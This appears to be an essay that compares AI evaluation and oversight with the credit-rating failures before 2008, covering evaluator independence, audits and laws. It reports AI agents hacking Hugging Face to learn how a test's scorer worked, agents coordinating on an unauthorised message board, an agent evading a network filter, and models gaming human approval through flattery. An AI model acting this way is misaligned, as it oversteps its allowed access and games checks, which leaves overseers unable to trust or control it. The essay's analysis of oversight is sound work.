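Some people in the ratings market knew that something was wrong. Moody's managers knew that their real limit for an Aaa grade was looser than the published one, and S&P's monitoring team expected downgrades that nobody mentioned to the buyers of new CDOs. An AI training run has no such people in it. It reinforces whatever the grader scored well, and the developer may not know that the answers have become more convincing without becoming more correct, as they did in the approval studies. The Justice Department could draw on doubts that S&P's employees had written down, but a developer that never noticed a fault would have no such record for investigators to find.

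A capable model, however, may learn what its scorer checks and use that to decide what to do. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well a large group of AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) could hack into computer systems, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Banks that ran the rating agencies' models before submitting a deal wanted the same kind of knowledge, though they got it legally.

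This was a hacking test, so it is weak evidence about models trained to please users. The difference in intent is large for a chatbot that drifts into flattery but small for an agent that investigates its scorer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one outside group, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether the company's safeguards would detect it. Even if Apollo's findings are reassuring, the models could still be gaming approval, because that requires no hidden aim.

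### Truth

Lenders record which mortgage payments homeowners make and miss, so economists could add up, years later, what the bonds had lost. Many AI answers leave no such record of whether they were right. If a model summarises a long report for a manager who doesn't read it, the manager may never learn that the summary was wrong. Errors of this kind could last longer than the errors in the ratings did, so in this respect the comparison probably makes AI look safer than it is.

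But AI also has an advantage, because its answers can often be checked sooner than credit ratings could. In 2006, nobody could find out at any price how that year's mortgages would perform in 2009. The right answer to a factual question or a programming task often exists already, and a developer can pay an expert to find it. Suppose one system is wrong 5 percent of the time and another 10 percent. With about 430 checked answers from each, a standard statistical test will detect the difference four times out of five. Developers can afford that many checks for computer code, but this method doesn't help with questions that nobody can yet score, such as whether a new AI system is safe.

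Evaluators have already begun to rely on AI to answer part of that last question. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR counted over 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had exchanged, so each investigator would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day to cover them all. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

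The CDO analysts did something similar when they based their own judgments on mortgage bond grades they had not checked. The investigators, however, told their readers that they were relying on unchecked judgments.

### Sceptics

An investor who doubted subprime bonds could make a lot of money by buying protection on them, but no one can buy protection on an AI system's answers. An investor can bet against the shares of a listed company that builds such systems, but the share price depends on what customers will pay, and customers may be happy with wrong answers.

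Professional evaluators have almost the opposite incentive. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Employees of AI companies may be cautious too. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to be a CNBC story. OpenAI disputes their account.

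Competitors are the closest equivalent to short sellers, since they can win customers by exposing a rival's faults, as when Cohere researchers criticised Chatbot Arena. But a competitor has little reason to publicise a weakness that its own models share, and most developers train on some form of human approval.

Short sellers did not fix the ratings in time either, and banks built synthetic CDOs from their bets. The lack of short sellers may therefore matter less for AI than it first seems. But AI has no public price that falls when informed people lose confidence, whereas buyers of mortgage bonds had the ABX index, even if many ignored it.

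### Spread

In 2008, the harm spread through leverage and runs. A wrong answer from an AI system doesn't force other people to sell assets, so an AI failure would have to spread some other way to do comparable harm.

The process Christiano describes, in which institutions come to rely on figures that mean little, is slow. The approval studies show the mechanism on a few hundred questions, but they can't show how much harm it does across an economy.

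Agents that act inside other people's computer systems could do damage faster. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, warned that such systems could cause havoc in banking and infrastructure, Jefferson Public Radio reports. There is some evidence that faults can spread. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the Hugging Face attack after communicating on an unauthorised message board. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency. These incidents harmed outsiders, but they have not caused one firm's trouble to weaken the next, as happened in 2008.

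Another proposed comparison concerns AI that helps to build its successors. An unnoticed flaw could pass from one model to the next, as an error in a mortgage bond's grade passed into the CDO that held the bond. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports fears that the top companies are getting close to systems that can build more powerful ones on their own. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model, Claude, wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure measures Claude's share of the code, not whether errors accumulate or staff catch them.

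The simplest way AI could cause systemic harm is through many organisations using the same few models. Suppose three hospitals use unrelated systems that each miss a certain illness 5 percent of the time. If a patient with the illness visits all three, the chance that every system misses it is about 1 in 8,000. If the hospitals all use the same system, and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 20. CDO investors had the same problem, because their mortgage pools looked separate but depended on the same house prices.

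A shared mistake needs something to amplify it before it causes systemic harm. In 2008 that was leverage, which left banks unable to absorb a moderate loss. The nearest equivalent with AI might be organisations that no longer employ people who can do or check the work when the system fails. The harm would then depend on how much of the work people could still take over, which is harder to measure than a bank's capital.

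### Correction

AI developers have already reversed course several times without a collapse. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days in 2025, and the pauses in 2026 were larger. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had stopped some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

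On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of software tools for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported.

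A developer can withdraw a model more easily than a rating agency could cut a grade. The model usually runs on computers controlled by the developer, which can restore an older version in hours. When S&P downgraded a bond, the bond's owners lost money, and some had to sell. A pause delays the developer and reduces its revenue but doesn't weaken its customers' balance sheets. A developer loses this advantage if it publishes the model for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies.

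Most of the faults behind these pauses were visible. Users could see the flattery, and Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July covered break-ins that dated back to April. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes him as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If a court agrees with him, OpenAI had many warnings that did not lead it to pause.

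The shelved model is better evidence in the developers' favor. It failed internal tests because it didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it, and OpenAI acted before the public could use it. But testers can detect that kind of fault by checking the logs to see whether an agent went where it wasn't allowed. None of these pauses concerned wrong answers that people had approved of. So developers have shown that they can act quickly on faults that someone sees. Rating agencies also cut their ratings once borrowers were visibly defaulting, but banks already held the bonds by then.

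### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators could find the faults that users miss, as the rating agencies were supposed to do for bonds. Developers now promise to let such evaluators work inside their companies, which they call embedded evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. When it named Accenture, Anthropic said that money from a shared pool or governments would be better, but that neither yet exists. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

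This is an openly acknowledged issuer-pays arrangement, but fees may matter less here than they did to the rating agencies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, which is a small sum for a firm of Accenture's size. A small nonprofit evaluator depends more on access to the models, which the developer also controls.

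METR has better terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have offices at Anthropic, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic has also compared embedded evaluators with bank examiners, while conceding that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a government agency, not the bank, picks the examiner.

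Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September 2026, but the programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme as voluntary work with credible partners but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

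| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What limits the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Bond ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer could keep a low first opinion private |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Anthropic | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff |
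| White House accord | The developer | The accord sets no terms |

SecureBio's terms are the closest to the old private ratings, because a developer that must approve a report can block a bad one. SecureBio has already published one review, so Anthropic has not used this power to keep it silent. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have asked developers to give several evaluation groups access and leave them full editorial control, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Editorial control makes it useful to have several evaluators. A developer that hired three and released only the most favourable report would be shopping for ratings as issuers did. If all three published, readers could average their findings.

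Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that OpenAI also wants time to fix what its assessors find before they publish. The delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but it also resembles what the bank did when it adjusted a deal after a poor first opinion and showed investors only the new version. The delay does less harm if the report still describes the original fault.

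### Accords, laws and nine other industries

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It asks each company for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and names no auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different rigour. Another auditor, writing in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), wants rules that would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors would gain from stricter rules, but undercutting did happen among the rating agencies.

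States have started to write such rules. In September 2026, California passed one law on standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a registry of evaluators. An expert panel was due to advise in November on whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators. The registry resembles the SEC's list of recognised rating agencies, which few competitors managed to join. A public standard for joining would reduce the risk that the registry also shuts out competitors.

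Illinois has also passed an audit law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, predicts that the new auditors will work like accounting firms. Companies choose and pay their accountants too, so this model would not remove the conflict of interest, though in the United States a public board inspects the accountants' work.

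People who support outside audits disagree about how well legal requirements work. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong ones can stop companies from testing for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law is their only reason for an assessment. The ratings case suggests looking at what the law rewards. The capital rules rewarded high grades, so issuers and buyers both had reason to want a generous agency. A law that required a thorough inspection and a published report, but attached no benefit to a good result, would give a developer less reason to shop for a lenient auditor. The accord also attaches no benefit to a good result. This is an important difference from bond ratings, but it could disappear if insurers or government buyers began to ask for a pass.

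*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine auditing regimes in other industries divide this work between government and private bodies. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The paper ranks each by how uncertain and severe the risks were, how costly it was to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information was. Government bodies did more of the auditing where these were high. In aviation, government bodies help to design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges the auditors.

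The study classes auditors chosen by the audited company as likely to be lenient, because they want to be chosen again. This claim comes from earlier research on auditing. The study recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most critical AI tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave more standard audits to private firms under public oversight. It describes how the nine regimes divide the work but does not measure which works best. Some of its rankings rest on rough measures, such as using the number of news search results to measure public concern.

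The recommendation would still stop developers from choosing who runs the most important tests, which is the feature the AI pledges share with issuer-pays. It would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, and suggest paying for them with public money and industry fees. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits with bond ratings before 2008, also wants companies and governments to pool the money, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Congress dropped a comparable plan for bond ratings in 2010.
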